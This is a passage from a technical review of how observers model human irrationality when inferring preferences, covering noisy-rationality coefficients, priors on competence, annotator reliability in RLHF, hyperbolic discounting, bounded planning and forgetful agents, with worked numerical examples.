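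Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020), in *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, tested this kind of joint inference. Their simulated people steered a robot through areas with rules, such as zones to avoid and roads with a preferred direction. People differed in how much they cared about each rule and how well they steered. The observer considered between 5 and 20 sets of preferences, combined with six levels of expertise, and watched 20 trips. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues compared this observer with two others, one with a wrong fixed belief about the person's expertise and one with a wrong fixed belief about the person's preferences.

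The joint method estimated preferences better at every level of expertise. It quickly recognised poor drivers but couldn't tell bad drivers from very bad ones, although it improved as the number of trips rose to 40. The observer that assumed the wrong preferences did not improve with more trips, presumably because someone skilfully pursuing an unexpected aim looks like someone failing at the expected one. These results show that wrong assumptions do harm, but not that joint inference beats a sensible fixed β, because the fixed values were deliberately chosen from the wrong end of the scale. The joint method also got worse when the true values were missing from its list.

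Joint inference works with apples and pears because the values are fixed at 1 and 0. If the scale of the rewards is also unknown, how the product βd is divided between β and d depends on the priors. Suppose the canteen customer chooses 7 salads and 3 burgers, β is 0.3 or 4, d is still 2, 0.5 or −1, and all combinations are equally likely. The posterior is then split almost evenly between d = 2 (0.46) and d = 0.5 (0.44). If the customer went on choosing in the same proportions, the observer would eventually become certain that β = 0.3 and d = 2, but only because their product, 0.6, is the closest on the list to 0.85, the log-odds of a 7-to-3 split.

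If the observer can calibrate β, they can narrow the prior over it and then average over the narrowed prior. Otherwise, averaging over a wide range of β with normalised rewards seems a better default than any single value. A low estimate of β may also be a sign that the model of the agent is wrong.

### One β for each person or situation

So far each agent has had a single β, but people differ in skill, and the same person may be careful at one task and careless at another. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (Beliaev and Pedarsani, 2024) gives each demonstrator i a rationality coefficient βᵢ, called the precision, and a bias εᵢ, which is the difference between the reward the demonstrator pursues and the true reward that all demonstrators are supposed to share. The method alternates between estimating the shared reward and each person's parameters. It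 lowers a person's βᵢ when the model of that person earns more reward than their actual demonstrations, and raises it when the model earns less.

Setting every β to 1 and every bias to 0 reduces the method to an ordinary one that treats all the demonstrations as coming from one expert. Beliaev and Pedarsani prove that this ordinary method can do only as well as the average demonstrator. On simulated grids, their method's policies scored 30% higher on average, and the gain was greatest when the demonstrators were consistent but biased, a case where a better β would not have been enough. In a simulated spacecraft landing with noisy, biased demonstrators, their method scored 28% above the best demonstrator, while a method that treated all demonstrators alike scored 32% below. Adding recordings of human players to simulated expert play raised the Space Invaders score from 768 to 910.

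The method can improve performance without finding the true reward. If one driver acts as though speed were worth 3 and another as though it were worth 1, its true value could be 2, with biases of +1 and −1, or 0, with biases of +3 and +1. The method penalises large biases, which favours the first explanation, but if every driver overvalues speed, it will include their shared error in its estimate of the true reward. Beliaev and Pedarsani give no guarantee that the method recovers the true reward.

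Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes letting β vary with the situation, so a driver can be modelled as reliable on a motorway and unreliable when parking. With only one driver, the scale problem then arises in every situation, because clumsy parking could mean either that the driver lacks skill at parking or that they don't much care how the car ends up. Lerner therefore assumes several people with the same goal and different skills. The paper has only preliminary results.

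### Unreliable annotators

The people whose judgements train language models also differ in reliability, but the standard method pools their answers as if they came from one person. Suppose one annotator picks response A over response B 95% of the time and another picks B 55% of the time. A wins 70% of the pooled comparisons, and at β = 1 the reward model scores it 0.85 higher than B. This is reasonable if the second annotator is nearly indifferent. If the second annotator prefers B as strongly as the first prefers A but answers carelessly, their preferences are evenly balanced, and A scores higher only because the first annotator is more consistent.

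*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review of the field's statistical problems, lists several studies that give each annotator a separate β and others that let β depend on the context or on facts about the annotator. *PEBS* (2026) keeps a shared reward model and adjusts its calibration for each annotator. It pulls each annotator's estimates towards the group's, a method called shrinkage, to avoid reading too much into a handful of answers. This is the same idea as learning a prior from the canteen's regulars. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) goes further and treats bias as dependent on the context and the particular response, so the same annotator could count as reliable on some comparisons but not others.

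Fitting these models requires a record of who gave each answer. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof by Qin and colleagues that pairwise choices alone can't reveal the mix of preferences in a varied group, and that rankings of three or more responses are needed. For example, if A gets 75% of the votes against B, everyone may prefer A but choose B by mistake a quarter of the time, or three quarters of the annotators may always prefer A and the rest always prefer B. Asking the same annotators again would help distinguish these cases, because people who make random mistakes will sometimes change their answers.

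*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes checks of this kind. It scores annotators on whether their answers stay the same over time and when the framing of the question changes, then multiplies each annotator's contribution to the training loss by their score. Because the loss is a negative log likelihood, this raises each annotator's likelihood to the power of their score, so the score acts like a separate learning rate η for each person rather than a separate β. An unreliable annotator's answers count for less, but the model still assumes β = 1 for each of them. The checks also can't establish accuracy, since an annotator who always picks the longer response would pass all of them.

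## Priors on how well the agent acts

The methods so far infer what an agent wants and use β to express how reliably it acts. Sometimes the observer already has a rough idea of the goal and wants to infer the policy instead. For example, people who phone a customer service line usually want to finish the call quickly, and the designer of an automated phone system needs to predict what they will do. The belief that callers act sensibly belongs in the prior, because it makes some policies more probable than others before the observer has heard any calls.

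Assuming that an agent is competent makes an apparent mistake more informative if the observer doesn't know the agent's goal, but less informative if the observer knows the goal and is predicting what the agent will do. Suppose a chess grandmaster makes a move that looks like a blunder. An observer who doesn't know whether the grandmaster is playing for a win or a draw can learn a lot about which it is, because strong players rarely move without a reason. If the observer already knows that the grandmaster wants to win, they should learn little from the move about how the grandmaster will play similar positions, because strong players rarely repeat a blunder.

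| | Goal unknown | Goal roughly known |
|---|---|---|
| What the observer infers | The reward function | The policy |
| Where assumed competence enters | The likelihood, through β | The prior, through the optimality weight α |
| Effect of assuming more competence | The choices count for more | The choices count for less |
| Effect of a weight of 0 | Only the prior counts | Only the choices count |

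### A prior that favours good policies

Syed and Schapire (2012), in *Imitation Learning with a Value-Based Prior*, a paper first presented in 2007, had phone systems in mind. Designers usually write the reward function for such a system by hand and adjust it until the behaviour looks right, so Syed and Schapire thought it misleading to treat that function as correct. They use it only to form a prior over the policy π of the agent they observe, whom they call the mentor:

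P(π) ∝ exp(α × V(π))

V(π) is the total reward the policy can expect in the observer's rough model of the task. Each extra unit of value multiplies a policy's prior probability by e^α. A policy already gives the probability of every action, so the likelihood needs no softmax and no β. To find the most probable policy, the observer maximises

Σ K(s, a) × log π(a | s) + α × V(π)

where K(s, a) is the number of times the mentor took action a in state s. The first term is the log likelihood. At α = 0 it stands alone, and the estimated probability of each action is how often the mentor took it.

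Consider a single state with a good action worth 1 and a bad one worth 0. The observer sees 2 good choices and 3 bad ones. If p is the probability of the good action, the policy's value is also p, so the observer maximises 2 ln p + 3 ln(1 − p) + αp. The table shows the result, and what happens with ten times as many choices in the same proportions:

| α | Estimated p after 5 choices | Estimated p after 50 choices |
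|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.63 | 0.42 |
| 20 | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.94 | 0.63 |

With α = 5, the prior leads us to estimate after five choices that an agent that mostly chose badly probably chooses well, but after 50 choices the prior has almost no effect. Only the ratio of α to the number of choices matters, so α = 50 with 50 choices gives the same estimate as α = 5 with 5. These estimates are posterior modes. The posterior mean for α = 5 after five choices is 0.58.

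In a task with many steps, the value depends on products of probabilities from different steps, and the objective can have several peaks. Syed and Schapire therefore work on one time step at a time:

1. Start with a random policy, which can differ from one time step to the next.
2. Pick a time step and hold the policy fixed at all the others. The value is now linear in the probabilities that can still change, so this smaller problem has no false peaks.
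3. Solve it with a one-dimensional search in each state.
4. Move on to the next time step, and keep cycling until the objective stops rising.

The solution in step 3 gives each action the mentor took probability K / (z − B), where K is the number of times the mentor took it and z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. B is α times the probability of reaching the state times the value the agent can expect after the action. In the example with five choices and α = 5, the mentor took the good action twice and the bad one three times. B is 5 for the good action and 0 for the bad one, and z is 8.16, so the probabilities are 2/3.16 = 0.63 and 3/8.16 = 0.37. Because B includes the probability of reaching the state, the prior has most influence where the agent is likely to go, and evidence from one state can change the estimate in another.

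Syed and Schapire prove that the algorithm converges, though possibly to a local peak. In practice, they needed only a handful of iterations.

### Mazes with hidden obstacles

Syed and Schapire tested the prior in mazes of 30 by 30 cells, where a mentor travelled from one corner to a reward in the opposite corner. Each move had a 30% chance of ending in a random neighbouring cell. Obstacles filled 15% of the cells, and the penalty for hitting one averaged about two thirds of the goal's reward. The learner was given information about the goal but not the obstacles, so its prior favoured heading straight for the goal. Under that prior, the mentor's detours looked like mistakes, even though the mentor's policy was optimal.

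The prior made the estimated policy more accurate at every value of α tested, over a range of three orders of magnitude. A Dirichlet prior, which in effect adds imaginary observations of the actions that look optimal, was more accurate than this prior at some settings with little data, but it became a handicap as the data grew.

The Dirichlet prior works poorly when there are several good ways to act. Suppose two actions are equally good and the mentor always takes the same one. After five choices, a Dirichlet prior worth five imaginary choices of each action gives the mentor's favourite a probability of (5 + 5) / (5 + 10) = 0.67. The value-based prior does not favour either action, so its estimate is already 1. Syed and Schapire filled their mazes with such ties by giving every action a twin with exactly the same effect. Without the twins, a single policy was much better than the rest, and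 they did not expect their value-based prior to have an advantage.

The prior helped less when the mentors were made worse by swapping the best action for a random one in some states and adding noise, but it still helped with mentors who achieved only about 80% of the optimal value. When the learner also had to estimate where each action led, the prior did worse than no prior at first and helped only after more data came in, probably because the learner was computing values from a poor model of the maze.

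Syed and Schapire give no principled way to set α, saying only that it should be higher for better mentors. An observer can at least simulate agents from the prior, as with priors over rewards. Under the prior in the single-state example, an agent chooses well 81% of the time on average at α = 5, and 95% at α = 20.

These figures don't carry over to larger problems. If the agent faces one of ten such states at random, and V is the average over the ten, α = 5 implies good choices only 54% of the time. Ten states allow many more mediocre policies than one state does, so a prior that favours good policies requires a larger α. An observer with enough data could instead choose the α that best predicts choices left out of the fit.

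### A prior on the shortfall

Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf proposed another kind of prior on competence, for observers who don't know the goal. They had used the softmax in their hierarchical model, but they call such a formula for the policy "rather awkward and hard to justify". They find it more natural to ask how far the agent's policy falls short of optimal. Their method has three parts:

1. Infer the policy from the choices alone, without reference to rewards.
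2. Put a prior on the shortfall ε, the value that the policy gives up compared with the best policy, measured from the starting state where the gap is largest. An exponential prior with rate c makes small shortfalls the most probable and has an average of 1/c.
3. For each possible policy and shortfall, keep the reward functions under which the policy loses less than ε, and share the probability among them. Averaging over policies and shortfalls gives a distribution over rewards.

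Suppose the observer is sure that the canteen customer takes salad 70% of the time, and salad is worth d more than a burger. If d = 2, the customer gives up 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 per lunch. The loss is 0.15 if d = 0.5, and 0.7 if d = −1, because the customer then makes the wrong choice 70% of the time. A shortfall of 0.5 allows only d = 0.5, while a shortfall above 0.7 allows all three equally. Leaving out shortfalls below 0.15, which none of the hypotheses allows, the results are:

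| Rate c | d = 2 | d = 0.5 | d = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.02 |

With a higher c, the observer assumes a more competent agent, and the behaviour is more informative. Raising c therefore has an effect in the same direction as raising β, although c belongs to a prior. The direction depends on what the observer is trying to infer, which here is again the goal.

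The table also shows that the observer learns less from the choices after dropping the softmax. With the ten lunches and β = 1, the noisy-rationality rule gave d = −1 a probability of only 0.01, because under that rule an agent is never more likely to choose the worse option than the better one. At c = 1, the shortfall prior gives d = −1 almost as much weight as d = 2, since the two losses are nearly equal. It therefore allows for a customer who likes burgers but orders salad out of habit.

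The bounded-rationality argument for the softmax also starts from how far the agent falls short of optimal behaviour on average. The softmax is a reasonable default when the observer knows nothing else about the agent, but it describes someone with fixed habits poorly.

The shortfall prior also has a weakness. If a reward function makes all actions equally good, no action can be a mistake, so the function fits every policy perfectly. A function that makes them nearly equal fits almost as well. The observer has to limit the influence of such functions by giving them less initial weight.

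Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf tested the shortfall method on a chain of five states. With longer demonstrations, it consistently did better than imitating the demonstrator, whereas their softmax method converged slowly. They attribute the difference to sampling. The shortfall method draws policies that already fit the data, while the softmax method draws rewards and values of β from the prior, most of which fit badly. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about which model describes agents better.

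### Learning an agent's habits

An observer who keeps the whole distribution over policies, instead of only the most probable one, can update it while watching a particular person. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, do this with a prior of the same form as Syed and Schapire's. (They write the optimality weight as β.)

In one example, a person can walk to work by route A, B or C, with rewards of 4, 5 and 1, and takes route A four days in a row. The noisy-rationality rule with β = 1 gives route B a probability of 72% on the fifth day, the same as on the first. If the rewards and β are known, the rule treats each choice as independent, so past choices can't affect the prediction. The policy distribution instead gives route A a probability of 73% on the fifth day.

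This figure follows from α = 1 and equal initial weight on every policy. Route A starts at 35%, rises to 52% after one day and reaches 73% after four. The observer has learned that this person's policy is to take the second-best route, but has not changed their mind about which route is best.

Laidlaw and Dragan assume that the observer knows the rewards, and leave reward inference to future work. But their idea also applies to the daily smoker, who is either content and gains 1 from each cigarette or wants to quit and loses 1. Each hypothesis has its own distribution over policies, with α = 1 and value measured as the average reward per evening. The probability that the smoker is content then rises from 0.10 to 0.13 after one evening and 0.19 after seven. Under the noisy-rationality rule, it was above 0.99 after seven.

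However long the person keeps smoking, the probability never exceeds 0.23, because the evidence can't multiply the odds by more than e^α, which is about 2.7 here. Once the observer knows that the person always smokes, further evenings add no evidence. This model therefore prevents false certainty about the smoker, which a fixed learning rate η only delays. But it also prevents the observer from ever becoming convinced about someone who really is content. α would have to be more than 2.2 to overturn prior odds of 9 to 1.

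*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) takes a similar approach with a finite list of policies. The robot has a "policy bank" for each goal, which contains realistic ways a person might pursue it. It assumes the person keeps to one goal and one policy throughout an interaction.

*Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) separates a person's strategy from its execution and applies the noisy-rationality rule to both, with a separate coefficient for each. This lets the observer describe someone who chooses a roundabout plan but carries it out precisely.

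### Predicting people in a kitchen

Real tasks have far too many policies to list, so Laidlaw and Dragan train a neural network that takes the current state and a vector of random numbers, and outputs action probabilities. Each vector corresponds to a different policy. Training rewards the network for producing diverse policies that earn a high return. They then simulate thousands of agents from the network and train a second model on the results to predict an agent's next action from its earlier ones, so neither model requires human data.

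The policy distribution was tested on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. Over episodes of about three minutes in three kitchen layouts, it predicted people's actions nearly as well as a model trained on recordings of other players, while the noisy-rationality rule did no better than random guessing.

That comparison makes the rule look worse than it is. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", meaning the player did nothing, so a model could score well by predicting "stay" often. Even a version of the method with no information about rewards scored well this way. Once Laidlaw and Dragan excluded these actions, the version without rewards predicted poorly and the noisy-rationality rule improved, but the policy distribution was still better than both.

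They also trained artificial partners to cooperate with each model of a human player, and tested them with a simulated player based on human recordings. Partners trained with the policy distribution did better in all three kitchens than those trained with the noisy-rationality rule. Surprisingly, giving the partners a memory of the player's earlier actions made little difference. The gain therefore seems to have come from training with a variety of plausible players rather than from adapting to a particular one, although the researchers note that partners with memory were harder to train.

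Laidlaw and Dragan got better predictions in every kitchen when the initial weights on policies favoured players who nearly always do the same thing in the same situation. Both their model and the noisy-rationality rule assume that people are usually close to optimal, and may do badly when people aren't.

### Starting from what people usually do

If recordings of other people are available, the observer can use them as the starting point and let value adjust it. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, choose a policy with high value but subtract a penalty for departing from a policy learned by imitation. In its simplest form, the result is

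π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a) / k)

where τ(a) is the probability that the imitation policy gives to action a, and k is the size of the penalty. Suppose 60% of commuters take route A, 30% take B and 10% take C, and the routes are still worth 4, 5 and 1. With k = 10 the model predicts 60%, 33% and 7%, close to what commuters usually do. With k = 1 it predicts route B 57% of the time, since value now counts for more. So 1/k plays much the same part as the optimality weight α.

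In chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues found that this combination predicted human moves more accurately than imitation alone, and also played better. In the strategy game Diplomacy, a related method predicted human moves as accurately as imitation and played much better. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2022) describes an agent that models the other players with a high penalty, so that they behave like people, and chooses its own moves with a lower one.

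Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *AssistanceZero*, where they built an assistant that helps players build houses in Minecraft. The assistant has to work out which house the player wants from more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possibilities. The models of human behaviour that produced the best assistants combined a search for high reward with imitation of real players.

### How well the agent understands its world

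An agent can also choose poorly because it is wrong about what its actions will do. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (Herman et al., 2016) proposed inferring the agent's beliefs about the environment along with its rewards. This is difficult because different combinations of beliefs and rewards can explain the same behaviour. Someone may walk towards a distant door because the room behind it is very good, or because they wrongly think the door is close.

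Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, limit this ambiguity with a prior on how accurate the agent's beliefs are:

P(rewards, beliefs) ∝ exp(λ × Σ log P̂(next state | state, action))

P̂ is the probability that the agent's supposed beliefs assign to an observed transition, and the sum runs over all such transitions. At λ = 0 the agent could believe anything. As λ grows, the observer increasingly requires the agent's beliefs to match the real environment. λ resembles the learning rate η, except that it applies only to beliefs.

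Wei and colleagues tried three values of λ on a 5-by-5 grid, using 100 demonstrations by an expert who travelled from one corner to the opposite one. They expressed rewards as shares that add up to 1, with all of the true reward in the goal corner. They also tested the usual two-stage method, which estimates the environment first and then the rewards.

| Method | Share of reward placed in the goal corner |
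|---|---|
| Two-stage | 0.36 |
| λ = 0.001 | 0.21 |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.43 |
| λ = 10 | 0.41 |

All four identified the goal corner as the best cell, but the two-stage method and λ = 0.001 also placed high rewards far away from it. With a low λ, the inferred beliefs included impossible diagonal moves, mostly towards the goal, so the method explained the expert's behaviour partly by attributing optimistic beliefs to the expert. Assuming more accurate beliefs left the rewards to explain more of the behaviour, as one would expect when the goal is unknown. Raising λ from 0.5 to 10 changed the rewards little further but reduced the number of impossible moves.

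A high λ also makes the learned policy more cautious. The inferred beliefs must fit the data where data exist, but elsewhere the method favours beliefs under which departing from the expert's behaviour turns out badly. Wei and colleagues' method outperformed earlier methods in six of nine settings on standard simulated robots, with ten expert demonstrations for each robot. The experts in these tests had no known false beliefs, so a high λ was a good assumption. Wei and colleagues leave the choice of a prior for biased demonstrators to future work.

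## Agents whose mistakes are systematic

Independent slips average out as the observer sees more choices. Systematic errors like the smoker's don't, so more data make the wrong conclusion firmer.

### How more data make the error worse

Take the would-be quitter again, with prior odds of 9 to 1 against the person being content to smoke, and an observer who assumes β = 1. If the quitter's lapses are independent slips, as the observer supposes, they smoke on 27% of evenings. If a craving returns most evenings, they might smoke on 80%. The table gives the observer's probability that the person is content, when the person smokes on exactly these shares of evenings:

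| Evenings observed | Quitter with independent slips | Quitter with a craving |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.98 |
| 30 | under 0.000001 | over 0.999999 |

Lowering β only delays the error. At β = 0.1 the observer is 99% sure of the wrong answer after 113 evenings instead of 12. Averaging over β doesn't help either, because under the noisy-rationality rule no agent picks the worse of two options more than half the time. The observer will therefore conclude that someone who smokes on 80% of evenings likes smoking, whatever β is.

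Steinhardt and Evans show the same failure in a simulation of procrastination. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Writing lowers her utility by 1, finishing earns a reward R that the observer has to infer, and finishing later is very slightly worse. A perfectly rational agent would write the paper on the first day or never. Alice cares about the paper but leaves it until the last day.

One observer assumed that Alice was rational apart from noise, and inferred the noise level along with R. After Alice had waited six days, this observer was very confident that R was too small to justify the work, meaning that she didn't care about the paper. When she finished it on day nine, the observer attributed the whole sequence to noise, and its estimate of R returned roughly to its starting value. A second observer allowed that Alice might overvalue the present, and never became confident that she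 didn't care.

Hyperbolic discounting, a common model of temptation and procrastination, can produce Alice's behaviour. It divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures the strength of the discounting. Suppose k = 1, R = 2.5 and the reward comes the day after the work. Writing today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25, but writing tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33. Alice makes the same comparison every day and waits. On the last day her only alternative is not writing at all, which is worth 0, so she writes.

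### Why unlimited data would not be enough

Suppose an observer had unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that finding even a rough description of what the person wants would still be an open problem. Asking the person wouldn't solve it, because the table already contains their answers to every possible question, and those answers can be mistaken too.

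More data lead to better predictions, but even perfect predictions only let a machine copy a person's decisions, including the mistakes. To make better decisions than the person does, it also needs a model of which parts of their behaviour are mistakes. Predictive accuracy isn't enough to identify those mistakes, since a contented smoker and a quitter with a craving may smoke on the same evenings. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair", and doubts that it is any easier to write than a complete model of human behaviour.

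Christiano accepts that simple error models have been good enough for narrow tasks such as driving, but doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. The argument also matters less to an observer who only wants to match the person's performance. Its weakest step is probably the suggestion that modelling imperfections is as hard as modelling all of behaviour. An observer can do better than the noise model without modelling every imperfection, and in Alice's case adding a single one was enough to prevent a confident mistake.

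Selecting models by their predictive accuracy can also go wrong when the right explanation is among the candidates. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all of them, but a small error about how the work leads to the goal might bring its accuracy below 99%, and the observer would then choose the wrong model.

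One objection is that the details of the work would reveal the goal, because people study for an exam differently from how they read for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but not reassuring. They point out that simple models of word sequences predicted text better than models built on grammar, even though linguists had good reasons to expect the opposite. They suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, which here are those about day 100.

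They also list mistakes about the agent's situation that have the same effect as an unmodelled bias. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an observer who assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they like walking. If someone keeps forgetting a password, the observer may conclude that they enjoy resetting it.

### Donuts and the vegetarian café

Evans and colleagues built an observer that infers preferences, beliefs and biases together. It describes an agent by five things:

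- the utility of each outcome
- the agent's beliefs, such as how likely it thinks a restaurant is to be open
- whether it discounts hyperbolically and, if so, whether it is naive or sophisticated
- the strength of the discounting, k
- the noise in its choices, which is β in the notation used here

Each parameter has an independent uniform prior over a bounded range. The observer computes how an agent with each combination of values on a grid would behave, then applies Bayes' rule.

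Hyperbolic discounters change their minds as rewards get closer. With k = 1, $100 in 30 days is worth 100/31 = 3.2 now and $110 in 31 days is worth 110/32 = 3.4, so the agent prefers to wait for the larger sum. Thirty days later, the two sums are worth 100 and 55, and the agent takes the $100. A naive planner doesn't foresee this reversal because it assumes its future self will rank the options as it does now, while a sophisticated planner expects the reversal and plans around it.

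In the paper's main example, an agent walks through a small town to find lunch. The short route to a vegetarian café passes a donut shop. Each place has an immediate utility and a delayed one, so food can be tempting and regrettable. Suppose donuts give 4 on arrival and −2 one step later, the café gives 1 and then 5, and k = 1. From the start, the options look like this:

| Plan | Steps | Discounted value |
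|---|---|---|
| Nearest donut shop | 3 | 0.60 |
| Donut shop on the way to the café | 4 | 0.47 |
| Café by the short route | 6 | 0.77 |
| Café by a longer route with no donuts | 8 | 0.61 |

A naive agent sets off for the café by the short route. One step from the donut shop, the donuts are worth 4/2 − 2/3 = 1.33 and the café 1/4 + 5/5 = 1.25, so it stops for donuts. This looks irrational whichever food it prefers, since an agent that preferred donuts would have gone to the nearer donut shop. A sophisticated agent predicts that it would stop for donuts on the short route, which makes that route worth only 0.47, so it takes the longer one.

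Given the naive path, the observer in Evans and colleagues' model concluded that the agent was either very noisy or naive. A naive agent must have valued the café more than the donuts, or it wouldn't have set out for the café, but not so much more that it could resist the donut shop. This explanation works only for a narrow range of utilities. In the example above, the long detour makes sense only if the café's delayed utility is between about 4.9 and 5.4. Bayes' rule gives less weight to an explanation that needs such a narrow range, so the observer doesn't infer a bias every time one would fit.

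In a third example, the observer watched three lunches. The agent bought donuts twice and ate at the café once, after taking the long detour. The observer assigned a probability of 0.59 (± 0.05) to the agent preferring the café. A model without time inconsistency inferred a preference for donuts and attributed the café visit to noise. When Evans and colleagues made high noise less likely in the prior, the observer's probability that the agent preferred the café rose. This makes sense because the main rival explanation is that the agent preferred donuts and went to the café by accident, which requires noise.

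One detour can be stronger evidence than two purchases, because both kinds of agent buy donuts but few donut lovers walk a long way round to avoid them. The smoker could provide similar evidence. Suppose the observer assigns a probability of 0.10 to a contented smoker, 0.60 to a quitter with independent slips and 0.30 to a quitter with a craving, and that the contented smoker and the quitter with a craving both smoke on 73% of evenings. After seven cigarettes in seven evenings, the probability that the person is a contented smoker is 0.25. Further cigarettes will never raise it, because a quitter with a craving is equally likely to smoke them. But if the person then throws away a full packet, which a quitter might be ten times as likely to do, the probability falls to 0.03.

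### What people infer from the same behaviour

Evans and colleagues compared their observer with human judges because an imaginary agent's true preferences can't be checked. In the first experiment, 120 people saw either the naive or the sophisticated path, after two earlier lunches that suggested the agent preferred the café. They rated several explanations from 1 to 3. They rated giving in to temptation highest for the naive path and avoiding temptation highest for the sophisticated one.

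In the second experiment, people saw no earlier lunches and wrote their own explanations, 31 for the naive path and 40 for the sophisticated one. These could now include the agent not knowing about the nearer donut shop, or heading for a noodle shop that turned out to be closed. The top three explanations were the same for people and the model. Both ranked false beliefs and ordinary preferences above temptation. This fits the fact that temptation explains the agent's path only if the utilities fall within a narrow range.

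In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches, and 54% of them inferred a preference for the café. Evans and colleagues give a margin of 7 points, so the range includes an even split, and the usual 95% margin for 50 independent yes-or-no answers would be wider, at about 14 points. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that most people agree with the model. It suggests that people don't simply count purchases, since anyone who did would have inferred a preference for donuts.

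Agreement with human judges is also limited evidence that the inferred preferences are right, because people might make the same errors as the model. Evans and colleagues themselves call for other ways of testing such algorithms.

### Agents that plan only so far

Agents can also make repeated mistakes because planning is hard. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that plan a few steps ahead, act, and then plan again. One task is a maze with locked doors, single-use keys and three coloured gems. An agent that wants the blue gem might use its only key on the nearest door, then find a second locked door behind it. The agent has failed, but an observer can still infer from its choice of door which gem it wanted.

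Their model works as follows:

1. The agent draws a random search budget, which is the number of future situations it will consider before acting.
2. It explores possible futures, usually looking first at those that seem closest to the goal.
3. When the budget runs out, it commits to a partial plan that leads to a promising situation.
4. It follows the plan until it ends or something unexpected happens, then returns to step 1.

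The randomness is in the agent's planning rather than its actions. The agent carries out even a bad plan consistently, so one planning error can produce a long run of poor moves.

The observer uses a particle filter, which keeps a collection of weighted guesses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. After each move by the agent, the observer raises the weight of guesses that predicted the move and lowers the weight of the others. It extends a plan only when the agent has reached the end of it, so it never has to solve the whole task for every possible goal.

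Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the method with an observer who assumed noisy rationality. That observer's planning calculation often failed to finish on large tasks, so they also tested a version that was told in advance which situations the agent would visit. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first, three quarters of the way through an episode:

| Task (number of possible goals) | Limited search | Noisy rationality | Noisy rationality with advance information |
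|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi (3) | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Doors, keys and gems (3) | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.80 |
| Spelling words with blocks (5) | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| Attacks on computer servers (20) | 0.87 | 0.05 | 1.00 |

The large gaps between the first two methods come mostly from computation. With the planning problem removed, noisy rationality did slightly better at this stage in every task, even though many of the episodes came from agents that followed the limited-search model. A quarter of the way through, limited search was ahead in three of the four tasks. On the large tasks, it was also much faster than the version without advance information, taking 0.9 seconds per move in the gem maze compared with 154.

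Limited search matched human judgements much better than noisy rationality with advance information did. Eight people guessed the agent's goal at intervals during ten episodes, six of which involved backtracking or failure. The correlation with their average guesses was 0.89 for limited search and 0.51 for noisy rationality. In one episode the agent turned back for a second key, which it needed only for the blue gem. People switched to blue at once, but the noisy-rationality model still gave yellow the highest probability because the walk back was plausible as noise.

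Part of this gap probably comes from the choice of β. The noisy-rationality observer gave each goal a reward of 1, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, and used β = 1. Ten steps from the goal, a step towards it is worth only 0.07 more than a step away, which shifts the odds by about 8%. An observer with a higher β would have changed its beliefs more in response to each step.

The method also worked on agents that didn't match its model exactly. On recordings of five people, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem maze and 73% with the blocks, compared with 33% and 20% for guessing.

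People also save effort by relying on routines. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) gives the example of someone crossing a city who considers only walking or a taxi, though borrowing a friend's bicycle would be quicker. An observer who assumes the person considered every option might conclude that they enjoy sitting in taxis. Cundy and Filan apply the noisy-rationality rule to whole routines as well as single actions, and sum over all the sequences of routines that could have produced the observed behaviour. Their method predicted the goals of real players more accurately in Wikispeedia, a game of getting from one Wikipedia article to another by following links. But the number of possible sequences can grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

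### Agents that forget

Someone who checks three rooms for their phone has forgotten where they left it and is searching sensibly given what they remember. They aren't choosing rooms at random, and they don't enjoy visiting them. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models agents of this kind, which make good decisions from faulty memories.

In their test, an agent starts in a corridor. A room at one end shows an object, and the agent earns a reward by remembering the object and walking to the matching exit at the other end. At every step, it loses each remembered sighting with probability θ. At θ = 0.4, for instance, a single sighting has only a 0.6³ = 22% chance of lasting three steps. The agents learned to plan around their own forgetfulness:

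- At θ = 0, the agent looked once and went straight to the right exit.
- At θ = 0.4, it stayed to look several times before leaving.
- At θ = 0.7, it sometimes forgot on the way and went back to check.
- At θ = 1, it didn't bother to look and guessed.

An observer that assumes noisy rationality would have to explain the trip back as a slip or a liking for the room. To infer θ instead, Zhu and colleagues use two layers of particles. The outer layer contains candidate values of θ, and for each one, the inner layer contains simulations of what the agent might currently remember. When the agent moves, the observer computes how likely that move was for each simulated memory, and gives more weight to the values of θ under which the move was more likely.

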